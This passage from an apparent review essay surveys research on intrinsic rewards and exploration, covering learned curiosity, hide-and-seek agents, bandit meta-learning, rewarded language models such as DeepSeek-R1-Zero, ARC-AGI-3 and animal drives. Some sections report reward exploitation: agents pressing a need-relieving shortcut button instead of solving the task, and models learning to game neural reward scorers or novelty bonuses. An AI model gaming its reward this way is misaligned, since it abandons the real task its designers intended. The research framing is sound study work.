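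The conjecture implies that designers of very capable agents will have less reason to build in curiosity, but it doesn't imply that an agent will lose a built-in drive once it no longer needs it. Sorg and colleagues searched for a new reward at each planning depth, so none of their birds kept a reward chosen for a different depth. A bird that gained a memory but kept the weight of 0.989 would still get most of its reward from moving through the corridors.

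### Learning the reward over many lifetimes

Testing thousands of rewards one by one works only when each has a few adjustable numbers. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), Zheng, Oh and colleagues, including Silver and Singh, replaced this search with gradual adjustment. A neural network computed the internal reward from the agent's whole history, across many attempts at a task. The agent trained only on this internal reward, starting each lifetime with a new random policy. The researchers calculated how a small change in the reward network would alter the agent's training, and how that would alter the total task reward the agent collected over its lifetime. They then adjusted the network in the direction that increased this total.

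In one test, the agent had to find an invisible goal in a set of empty rooms. The goal stayed in one place for an agent's lifetime of 200 attempts, then moved for the next agent. A good internal reward should encourage the agent to explore new places until it finds the goal, and then to go straight back there on later attempts. Zheng and colleagues had written no curiosity term, but they found that the network learned, from task reward alone, to reward the agent for seeking information.

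The learned rewards also worked for different kinds of learners and in worlds where actions had different effects, while policies copied from one agent to another adapted poorly. Zheng and colleagues explain that a policy specifies how to act, while a reward specifies a goal that can still be right when the effects of actions change. Rewards are slower to take effect, however, because the agent must first learn from them.

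The outer search also needs feedback. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024) learns internal rewards without tracing their effect through the agent's training. Its search had access to detailed task rewards, and only the final tests used sparse ones. A learned drive may therefore help with sparse rewards partly because an earlier stage of training had frequent ones.

Evolution can shape rewards without anyone scoring the creatures that learn from them. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, simulated creatures that used up energy, ate, had offspring and died of hunger or old age. Each creature learned during its life from a reward with two inherited weights, one for eating and one for moving, and its offspring inherited those weights with random changes. The weight for eating became positive, as expected. Movement uses energy, so a small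 penalty for it would make sense, and one did evolve in some cases. In others, a large reward for movement evolved. Kanagawa and Doya found this surprising, because such a reward can make creatures too active and inefficient at finding food. A reward can persist if the creatures that inherit it reproduce well enough, so an evolved drive need not be the optimal reward in Singh and colleagues' sense.

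### A searched reward and a free button

A search also has no way of preparing a reward for situations that it never includes. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for drives in small worlds of rooms, keys and doors. The agent had four needs, which it could relieve by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing a door. If $h_k$ is the level of need $k$ and $w_k$ its weight, the internal reward is the fall in total need from one step to the next:

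$$r_t = V(h_t) - V(h_{t+1}), \qquad V(h) = \sum_k w_k h_k^2$$

Every need starts at 0.5. In the reward the main search selected, picking things up has a weight of 0.632, so the first pickup relieves that need completely and gives $0.632 \times 0.5^2 = 0.158$. Later pickups give nothing until the next attempt at the task. The agent trained on the sum of this reward and the task reward.

On a task not used in the search, agents with this reward succeeded in 46% of attempts, averaged over all of training, compared with 0.4% for agents with task reward alone and 6% for agents with a novelty bonus. An older, hand-designed reward reached 77%, but it was given specifically for picking up the key and opening the locked door. The reward found by the search was given for the first door of any kind, which may have been the wrong one.

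Metoyer then trained new agents on one of the original tasks, with an extra action that set all four needs to zero without penalty. Taking this action at the start immediately gives a reward of about 0.64, the most the drives can give in a whole attempt. Average success fell from 83% to 14%, well below the 29% that agents with only the task reward had achieved in a separate set of runs. An earlier study, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), found the same kind of failure with drives designed by hand, even though solving the task would still have earned those agents the most reward.

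Late in training, the agents pressed the button on 8% of steps, less often than an agent choosing at random among its seven actions would have. Their overall behavior remained close to random. The most likely explanation is that once the button has relieved every need, the agent is no longer rewarded for picking up the key, so it loses the intermediate rewards that would have led it to the door. This is one shortcut in one task, but the search could not guard against it because none of its worlds contained such a button. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable shortcuts in the search, but this would still leave out unforeseen ones.

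## Hide-and-seek and repeated bandits: exploring for the payoff alone

Metoyer's agents neglected their task because they could relieve their needs by pressing a button instead. An agent without built-in needs has no reason to press such a button, so it matters how much the task reward can achieve by itself. In two experiments, agents gathered objects, used tools or tried unfamiliar options even though their reward included no term for doing so.

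### Six strategies from one rule

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained simulated teams of hiders and seekers. The play area contains walls, boxes and ramps, and the agents can move the boxes and ramps or lock them in place. At each time step, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. The seekers can't move for the first 40% of each round, and neither team gets any reward during that time. The only other part of the reward is a penalty for straying too far outside the play area.

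At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. After about 100 million, the seekers learned to push a ramp up to a shelter and climb in. Ten million rounds later, the hiders were taking the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building shelters.

Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last strategy. But after 380 million rounds the seekers discovered that an agent standing on a box could grab it and still move, carrying the box along. They climbed a locked ramp to get onto a box and "surfed" it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes too.

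In these last rounds, the hiders secure a shelter, collect equipment and keep it from others, which fits Bostrom's description of acquiring resources. They get no direct reward for any of this, though someone who saw only these rounds might conclude that they like hoarding. Much of the building happens while the seekers are frozen and the reward is zero, so the hiders can have learned it only from the reward that comes later.

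Each new strategy made the other team's old one fail, so both teams always had more to learn. AlphaZero got the same benefit from playing against itself. The standard setup needed 31.7 billion frames and 34 hours of training to reach the stage where hiders lock the ramps. Versions that learned from much smaller batches of experience didn't reach that stage in the rounds allotted.

The designers helped in other ways too. They varied the layout from round to round, and fewer strategies appeared when the layouts varied less. During training, the network that estimated future reward could see objects hidden from the agents. The learning rule also included a small bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied, which is a simple form of exploration added by hand. OpenAI stresses that the agents had no direct incentive to explore, but this is true only of the reward.

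### The same world with a curiosity bonus

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in this world without the hide-and-seek game, using a bonus for reaching rarely visited situations. When the bonus counted only the positions of boxes, the agents moved boxes around "in a seemingly undirected fashion", as OpenAI put it. When it counted everything the agents could observe, they did less with the boxes, presumably because they could produce something new more easily in other ways. Neither this bonus nor RND led to anything like the hiders' shelters.

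However, the hide-and-seek agents had both a task reward and opponents, while the curious agents had neither. The comparison shows that novelty alone is a poor guide to useful behavior in a large world, but not whether hiders with an added curiosity bonus would have learned faster or slower.

Baker and colleagues then gave both kinds of agent five new tasks and let them continue learning. The hide-and-seek agents did better than the curious agents and untrained ones on three: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a set order, and moving boxes onto marked spots. They had no advantage in counting objects that had moved out of sight or, surprisingly, in building a shelter around an object. OpenAI suggests that the agents' skills were too tied to the original game to adapt quickly. Hiders had built shelters for millions of rounds but apparently had not learned to do it as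 a general skill they could use elsewhere.

### Why early information pays later

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, begin with children playing hide-and-seek. Even if a seeker isn't curious, she looks in unfamiliar places because knowing them will help her catch more friends in later rounds. The paper's experiments use a simpler game, the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". An agent has several machines with unknown chances of paying out and plays one each turn.

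In a repeated bandit, the agent faces the same machines for a block of turns before new ones replace them. Rentschler and Roberts replaced the machines with probability $1/n$ after each turn, so a block lasted $n$ turns on average.

Suppose one machine pays 0.6 per turn, while another pays either 1 every time or nothing, with equal probability. Trying the unknown machine yields 0.5 on average, which is worse than 0.6. But after one try the agent knows which machine is better, and from then on it earns 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half, or 0.8 on average. Its expected total for the block is

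$$0.5 + 0.8\,(n-1)$$

compared with $0.6\,n$ for staying with the familiar machine. With $n = 30$, trying the unknown machine yields 23.7 and staying yields 18. With $n = 1$, the totals are 0.5 and 0.6, so an agent that wants only reward should stay.

Rentschler and Roberts proposed that an agent will learn to explore for reward alone under three conditions:

- Recurring structure: the same situation comes back, so early information stays useful.
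- Memory: the agent retains what happened on earlier turns.
- Long-horizon credit: training counts later rewards toward the value of an earlier action.

### What the bandit agent earned

Rentschler and Roberts's agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model already trained on text. It read a record of past choices and payouts, estimated the value of each of three machines, and picked the one with the highest estimate. They compared it with ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, a standard method that keeps a range of plausible payout rates for each machine, draws one at random from each range, and plays the machine with the highest draw. A machine that has been played only a few times has a wide range, so it sometimes has the highest draw and gets played.

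A score of 0 in this table matches random play, and 1 matches a player who always knows the best machine:

| Average turns per block, $n$ | Language-model agent | Thompson sampling | ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.499 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.354 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.147 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.083 |

The lead over Thompson sampling at $n = 30$ is larger than the margins of error, though Thompson sampling is designed for much longer games. Memory also affected the score. An agent that could read back 1,024 tokens (the units in which a language model reads) scored 0.704, while one limited to 32 tokens scored −0.052. More memory didn't always help, since an agent with 256 tokens scored 0.792.

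Surprisingly, the network did not need long-horizon credit to explore in the bandit. Rentschler and Roberts trained a version that counted only the immediate payout, so information for later turns had no value in training. This version did about as well, and it still varied its choices at first and settled down later. They suggest that the network's estimates shift with the details of its record in a way that resembles random draws, so picking the highest estimate works rather like Thompson sampling. They acknowledge that they have no theory to establish this.

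The long horizon did help in Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole and gets more reward for getting there sooner. The agent scored 0.670 with long-horizon credit and 0.408 without it. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, found a related effect when they trained a language model on linked attempts at Minesweeper. The model solved 74.4% of games within three attempts, compared with 55.1% for the best conventionally trained version, but it did worse on the first attempt.

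The bandit scores measure reward, but Rentschler and Roberts treat them as a measure of exploration. When the machines change after every turn, nothing the agent has learned can help, so every method scores close to zero however much it explores. Thompson sampling still explores at $n = 1$, and its score collapses too. The drop in the agent's score to 0.043 therefore shows that information had become useless, but the agent may have been exploring as much as before. The score with a 32-token memory is ambiguous in the same way.

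The agent's recorded movements in Frozen Lake are more direct evidence. Over ten trials on one map, it never reached the goal in the first three rounds and later concentrated on routes that led there. In some trials it found the goal early by luck and stopped exploring.

### The exploring that the designers supplied

Rentschler and Roberts trained their agent on records of uniformly random play rather than on data it collected itself, and before each test they filled its memory with more random play. The agent therefore started each test with many tries of every machine already in memory. This method would work poorly in Montezuma's Revenge, where random play rarely reaches even the first key.

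The objection limits the result but doesn't refute it. An agent has to explore during training to find out what earns reward, and once trained, it may also have to explore each new set of machines. Random play provided the exploration during training, but the agent learned how to deal with new machines from reward alone. Copying its training data would have scored only 0.

A weaker objection is that the agent was a pretrained language model. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, trained small networks from scratch on bandits, and these networks also learned to explore. But the learning rule included a bonus for varied actions, which Lange and Sprekeler reduced during training, so they too supplied some exploration by hand.

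### When reward teaches an agent not to explore

Even when all three conditions hold, an agent may learn to avoid exploring. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, used a bandit in which one machine always pays 0.5 and the others pay 0 on average, though some pay far more. An agent has 100 turns, so it should look for a better machine and then stay with it. They trained agents with RL², a method that gives the agent a memory and rewards it for its total payoff over all the turns. In four of five runs, the agent learned to play only the safe machine, for a total of exactly 50. The average over all five runs was 56.1, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling.

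An untrained agent can't yet make good use of what it finds. It may find an excellent machine and not return to it, so exploring lowers its total reward and training makes it explore less. Once it stops exploring, it can't learn to use discoveries. When Norman and Clune reduced the safe machine's payout to 0, this problem disappeared and RL² did well.

They avoided the trap by training two policies. One tries to score well using the information it has, and the other is rewarded when its exploration improves the first one's next score. The pair averaged 127.7. Both policies still learn from the task reward, but the designers decided that one should only explore. Rentschler and Roberts probably avoided the trap by using random training data, since an agent that avoids exploration can't reduce the information in data it didn't collect.

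Not exploring can also be the right answer. Lange and Sprekeler's agents chose between a machine that always pays 0 and a risky one that pays an unknown average $\mu$. Across many bandits, $\mu$ averages −1 with a standard deviation of $\sigma_p$. In a lifetime of $T$ turns, the best number of initial tries of the risky machine is

$$n^* = \arg\max_n\;\Big[-n + (T-n)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mu\,\mathbf{1}(\hat{\mu}>0)\big]\Big]$$

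$n$ is now the number of tries, and $\hat{\mu}$ is the agent's estimate after them. Each try loses 1 on average. The second part is what the agent earns in its remaining turns, when it plays the risky machine only if its estimate is positive. If payouts have no noise and $\sigma_p$ is 2, one try leads to an average gain of about 0.40 on each later turn, so a try is worthwhile in a lifetime of four turns but not three. If $\sigma_p$ is 0.5, the risky machine is so rarely good that the lifetime has to exceed 230 turns for a try to be worthwhile.

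The trained networks mostly followed this rule. Near the boundary, where exploring was only slightly better, Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with the same reward and environment, varying only their random starting values. Some explored and others never tried the risky machine.

### Would a trained agent stop?

An agent that explores only to earn more reward should stop exploring when its tasks no longer repeat. Neither of the two main experiments tested this on an already trained agent. Rentschler and Roberts don't report moving an agent trained on 30-turn blocks to machines that change every turn, and Baker and colleagues don't report what trained hiders do without seekers.

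Removing the seekers wouldn't be a sufficient test. With nobody to see them, the hiders would get +1 at every step whatever they did, so building shelters wouldn't reduce their reward. The tester would also need to add a small penalty for moving boxes, make sure the hiders could tell that both rules had changed, and let them keep learning.

There is some reason to expect an agent to stop exploring when it is useless. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, found that agents with memory, trained across many prediction and bandit tasks, learn to behave like ideal agents that make the best use of uncertain information. Such an agent explores only as far as the information improves its later choices. But training encourages this behavior on tasks like the training tasks, and those may never include one where exploring is useless.

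The available tests on trained agents give mixed results. In a maze, Lange and Sprekeler's agents went to a nearby small reward instead of a distant large one when too little time remained, as an agent exploring for payoff should. But agents did worse the more the testers changed the length of their lifetime. They had a clock but couldn't know that the deadline had moved, so their worse performance doesn't show that they valued exploring for its own sake.

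DeepMind's AdA, an agent trained on a vast range of simulated tasks, was given the number of attempts it would get. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), its score on the first attempt was almost identical whether it had one attempt or eight. AdA may have explored just as much when it had no later attempt in which to use what it learned, or it may never have sacrificed reward to explore. Norman and Clune lean toward the second explanation.

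The agent that Rentschler and Roberts trained without a long horizon is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that exploring is a means to reward. Its training gave no credit for later benefits, so it can't have learned to explore for their sake. If its exploring is a side effect of unsteady estimates, as they suggest, it might continue after the information stops being useful, even though exploring itself was never rewarded.

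An agent can also have an internal reward that nobody wrote down. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) describes a simulated robot that was given one observation of a block in the correct bin and no reward. It learned to push and pick up the block before ever placing it there. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies the same algorithm in mazes and a puzzle. It shows that the algorithm in effect rewards the agent for reaching states that resemble the goal in the agent's own learned representation. Places the agent has searched without success come to resemble the goal less, so it moves on. Once it finds the goal, the states along the successful route come to resemble the goal more, so it keeps using that route. The agent is looking for the goal throughout, though its behavior looks like curiosity that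 fades.

*Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes the Horizon Task, a cleaner test that psychologists already use with people. Participants first make a few instructed choices between two slot machines, which controls how much they know about each. They then get either one free choice or six. The experimenters look mainly at the first free choice, when participants in both groups have comparable information but only those with six choices can use what they learn. A trained agent could play the same game if it could tell how many choices remained. If it explores for the payoff, it should try the less familiar machine more often with six choices left than with one.

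## Language models rewarded for correct answers

The language model that Rentschler and Roberts trained on slot machines had already learned to predict human text. The most capable AI systems of 2026 also learn from human writing before anyone rewards them for results. They check their own work, drop approaches that fail and figure out the rules of unfamiliar games. But because of that earlier training, it is harder to tell where their exploring comes from than it was for an Atari agent.

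### Predicting text, then earning reward

The first stage of training, pre-training, uses an enormous collection of text. A neural network with parameters $\theta$ learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, by reducing this quantity:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 if the network gave that token a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the probability was 1%. The formula doesn't reward solving problems, but the network still learns some arithmetic, because arithmetic helps it predict what follows "7 × 8 =". It also learns how people work through problems, since their writing includes mistakes, corrections and second attempts. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly.

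In the second stage, the base model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, and a simple program checks its answers. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward depends only on success at the task and comes once per answer, much as AlphaZero's came once per game.

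### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that went through only these two stages. Its base model had 671 billion parameters and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers usually train a base model on worked solutions before they start rewarding it. DeepSeek skipped that step because human solutions often leave out checking and reflection, and copying them might limit what the model tried.

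The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections. It did not depend on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek also chose not to use a second neural network to score the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such networks during long training.

The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write 16 answers to each question and compares them with one another. An answer with reward $r_i$ gets the score

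$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose all 16 answers follow the format and 4 are correct. Each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

If all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. Agents face the same difficulty in Montezuma's Revenge, but pre-training had largely removed it for the language model. A network producing random tokens would almost never earn the reward, whereas the pre-trained model initially got 15.6% of its answers right on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. If every problem were equally hard, a group of 16 answers would contain at least one correct answer 93% of the time, since $1 - 0.844^{16}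 \approx 0.93$.

After 10,400 training steps, the model got 77.9% of its AIME answers right, well above the average human competitor's score. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised this to 86.7%.

The model's answers also grew much longer during training, as it increasingly checked its results, reconsidered earlier steps and tried other methods. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. In one example, an intermediate version of the model got partway through an equation, wrote "Wait, wait" and went back to the beginning. Like the hiders' shelters, these behaviors spread because they led to reward, although nobody had rewarded them directly.

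An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* also points to the pre-training text, which contained a great deal of mathematics and code. The base model had therefore already seen many examples of reasoning and could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to choose among. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek hadn't included them deliberately. So the model may already have known how to check its work and learned from the reward to do it more often.

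### What the base model could already solve

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving base models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

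A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training can therefore raise average accuracy while reducing the number of problems the model can solve given many attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance on one problem and 1% on another, and training changes these to 80% and 0%. Its average accuracy per attempt rises from 5.5% to 40%, but in 256 attempts it now solves only the first problem, whereas before training it would usually have solved both.

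Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, one attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
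| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems when given many attempts. A version trained on reward solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

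Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. The distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, so distillation had added abilities that training with rewards had not.

A base model could get some of these answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems. On AIME, they judged that five of the six problems they could assess had at least one valid solution. Their standard may have been generous, because one solution they display as correct contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out. In this problem, about a town's residents and their possessions, the base model first gets a negative number of people, rejects this as impossible, starts again and reaches the right answer of 73. But it adds the four groups of owners to 1,924 instead of 2,024, then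 treats 437 + 468 as 805 instead of 905. The example is still good evidence that a base model can backtrack without ever having been rewarded.

The drop in solvable problems is also small at first. Yue and colleagues compared six learning algorithms after brief training, and one of them, Reinforce++, slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts on all three problem sets. Losses were clearer after longer training on the same 2,000 problems. The largest models Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and the researchers leave open whether larger-scale training could surpass the base model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was about 20 times as large and trained for far more steps.

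*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reward can extend a model's abilities if training follows a curriculum. The choice of problems should matter because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it always fails but can learn from one it occasionally solves, and each success may bring harder problems within reach. MAGELLAN chose goals in Little-Zoo on a similar basis.

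Newer models make it less plausible that reward only brings out what the training text already contained. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem. No human text contained the proof. The base model might have produced it after an enormous number of attempts, but an ability that appears once in a billion attempts hardly counts as one in practice.

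### Why the answers become more alike

Rewarding a language model for correct answers tends to reduce the variety of what it writes. Researchers measure this variety by entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, and call a sharp fall in entropy during training "entropy collapse".

Rewarding correct answers can make a language model favor one method over another that works equally well. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 60% of attempts and by geometry in 5%, and fails in the other 35%. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. In basic reinforcement learning, the upward push on each method is proportional to $p_i(r_i - \bar{r})$, where $p_i$ is how often the model uses the method, $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward. The average is 0.65, so algebra gets a push of $0.60 \times 0.35 = 0.21$ and geometry gets $0.05 \times 0.35 = 0.0175$.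 Algebra gets 12 times the push because the model already used it more often. The model may then no longer try geometry on a later problem that only geometry can solve.

Yue and colleagues tested whether less varied answers explain why the trained model fails on problems the base model can solve. They raised the randomness of the trained model's word choices until its entropy matched the base model's. It then solved slightly more problems than before but still fewer than the base model, so reduced variety explains only part of the loss. Sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 also helped a little.

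### Curiosity bonuses for answers

Some researchers have responded by adding a built-in drive. *CDE* (2025), short for curiosity-driven exploration, gives a bonus for answers that the model itself found unlikely. For an answer $o$ with $T$ tokens, the bonus and the total reward are

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}), \qquad \tilde{r} = r + \min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B\right)$$

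where $q$ is the question, $\alpha$ scales the bonus and $\kappa$ limits it. With $\kappa = 4$, a correct answer worth 1 can earn at most 0.25 more for being surprising. A rare geometric solution would then earn more than a routine algebraic one, which counteracts the advantage that common methods have.

The cap also makes this drive much weaker than the ones used in Montezuma's Revenge. If wrong answers are worth 0, their bonus is also 0, so a model earns nothing for an original but wrong answer. The agents that Burda and colleagues trained on novelty alone had no such restriction. A bonus that depends on success also can't help with a problem the model never solves, which is where exploration would be most useful.

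*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) measures novelty in the network's internal activity instead. The method averages that activity over all the tokens in an answer to get a list of numbers, then compares that list with those for other answers to the same question. Answers unlike the rest get a larger bonus. Two answers that use different words for the same idea may therefore count as similar, whereas CDE could reward one of them just for its unusual wording. The paper reports that the method encourages exploration and presents it as a viable way to extend what models can reason about.

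*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies this bonus to tasks whose answers a program can't mark right or wrong. It rescales the bonus and adds it to the reward with a weight of 0.1, along with an optional bonus for usefulness inspired by Schmidhuber's theory of learning as compression. Because the novelty bonus compares answers within a group, a model could keep earning it throughout training by writing answers that differ from one another, whether or not the differences help. The small weight reduces the incentive to do this but doesn't remove it.

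### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of video-game-like puzzles from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Unlike a mathematics problem, each puzzle comes without a stated goal, so the player has to discover both the goal and the rules by acting. At each step, the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 colored squares and a list of allowed actions, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The score depends on how many actions the player takes on each level compared with people playing for the first time.

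ARC Prize ran a preview contest in 2025, with three public games for practice and three hidden ones for scoring. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists the leading agents, which chose their actions in quite different ways:

| Agent | How it chose actions | Score | Levels completed | Actions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Predicted which actions would change the screen | 12.58% | 18 | 255,964 |
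| Blind Squirrel | Mapped the screens it had seen, avoided loops and useless actions | 6.71% | 13 | 109,108 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Built a graph of screens and explored it | 3.64% | 12 | 278,158 |
| Fluxonian | Used a language model with a special-purpose programming language | 8.04% | 5 | 11,890 |

StochasticGoose, which won, came closest to having a built-in drive. Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3* explains that a small neural network learned to predict whether each action would change the picture, and the agent favored actions that were likely to. This is like giving the agent a reward of 1 for any change and a discount rate of zero, so that only the next step counts. In one game, the agent clicked nearly 350 times with no result before it learned which objects responded.

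A drive for visible effects is useful in games where most clicks do nothing, but it can't distinguish opening a door from flashing a light. StochasticGoose needed about 14,000 actions for every level it completed. Blind Squirrel made more use of each score improvement. It labeled earlier screens by their distance from that point, then trained a network to rank actions higher if they led toward the next improvement. ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were too easy to solve by random search.

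When the full benchmark came out in March 2026, the best verified score among leading language models was 0.51%. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 7.78% by July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to the model. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% and 100% in November, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

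The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. OpenAI had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by making the same two changes, without retraining the model. Memory matters here for the same reason as in the repeated bandit.

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes on the positions of objects, the effects of controls and its plans for the next few moves, in a compact notation it had made up for the game. ARC Prize points out that these games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world. Even so, learning a game's rules in fewer moves than a person is efficient exploration by ordinary standards.

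The open contest moved in the same direction. By mid-2026, all three leaders used pretrained language models, ARC Prize reports. Tufa Labs had replaced StochasticGoose with a model that writes and runs its own code, and found that hand-designed tools made it perform worse. The runner-up still kept a small hand-written rule, much like StochasticGoose's, that stops the agent from clicking on objects that never respond. Tufa Labs later won the 2026 contest with 72.56%, Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

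### Imitation as a source of exploration

Language models can also explore because they imitate people, a possibility the original dispute left out. The base model that rejected a negative number of residents had been trained only to predict text. It tried again because people usually do so when they reach an impossible answer.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is complicated evidence for the 2021 hypothesis because, although the task reward made the model check its work much more often, it had probably learned to check from human writing. A model can also learn from text some of the behavior that human drives produce, such as exploration, which comes partly from curiosity, even if no one builds those drives into its reward. Silver and Sutton have since objected to relying so heavily on human data.

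Experimenters should be able to separate the two influences by removing corrections, second attempts and expressions of doubt from the pre-training text, then applying the same reward for correct answers. If the model still began to check its work, that would show that reward can create the behavior as well as strengthen it. Starting with no pre-training would be a purer test, but Yue and colleagues argue that such a model would hardly ever find a reward because there are so many possible sequences of words.

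Imitated exploration could also behave differently in a devaluation test. A model that checks its work because people do might keep checking when it no longer helps, until further training weakens the habit. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the finished model uses fewer tokens on simple problems but still sometimes reasons too long about them. This is weak evidence of a leftover habit. The accuracy reward doesn't penalize length, so even a perfect reward maximizer might do the extra checking.

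Outsiders can't trace the strongest models' behavior to its source because the leading laboratories don't publish their training rewards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. It doesn't disclose whether the reward included a bonus for novelty or information, whether the model practiced on similar games, or how well its base model would have played them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained on the day of ARC Prize's results that little was known about how the system works (Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). Astra's scores show that a pretrained model can explore very well, but not whether a task reward was enough to produce that exploration, or whether the model values information, survival or resources for their own sake.

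## Animals: one evolutionary score, many innate drives

The people whose writing trains language models have evolved drives. Natural selection favors whatever leaves the most descendants, and that single score has produced animals with hunger, thirst, playfulness and curiosity. Both sides of the dispute cite this precedent. Silver and colleagues argue that one objective produced a whole mind. Critics such as Byrnes answer that this mind learns from many signals, none of which is reproduction itself.

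### Does curiosity come from food?

Animals are a precedent for built-in drives only if their drives are innate. Clark Hull thought that animals learn to like exploring, and he counted only hunger, thirst, sex, the avoidance of pain and the like as primary (innate) drives. In his theory, a primary drive begins with a physical deficit, or "tissue need". Eating, for example, reduces the deficit behind hunger, and that reduction reinforces whatever the animal did just before.

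In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without outside reward. He argued that they must have a drive to manipulate things. Singh and colleagues list other findings that fit Hull's theory badly. Under some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat. Rats will also cross an electrified grid to reach somewhere new, and monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window.

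The grid experiment is striking because it sets curiosity against pain, one of Hull's primary drives. But a rat that had often found food in new places might cross the grid hoping to find more. The better evidence against Hull is that exploration begins early and continues without food. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne concluded from such findings that exploration was unlikely to derive from hunger, thirst, sex or fear of pain.

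Hull's theory had trouble explaining even eating. Animals that aren't hungry still prefer some foods to others, and they will eagerly eat food that meets no apparent need. They will also work for electrical stimulation of the brain, which relieves no deficit.

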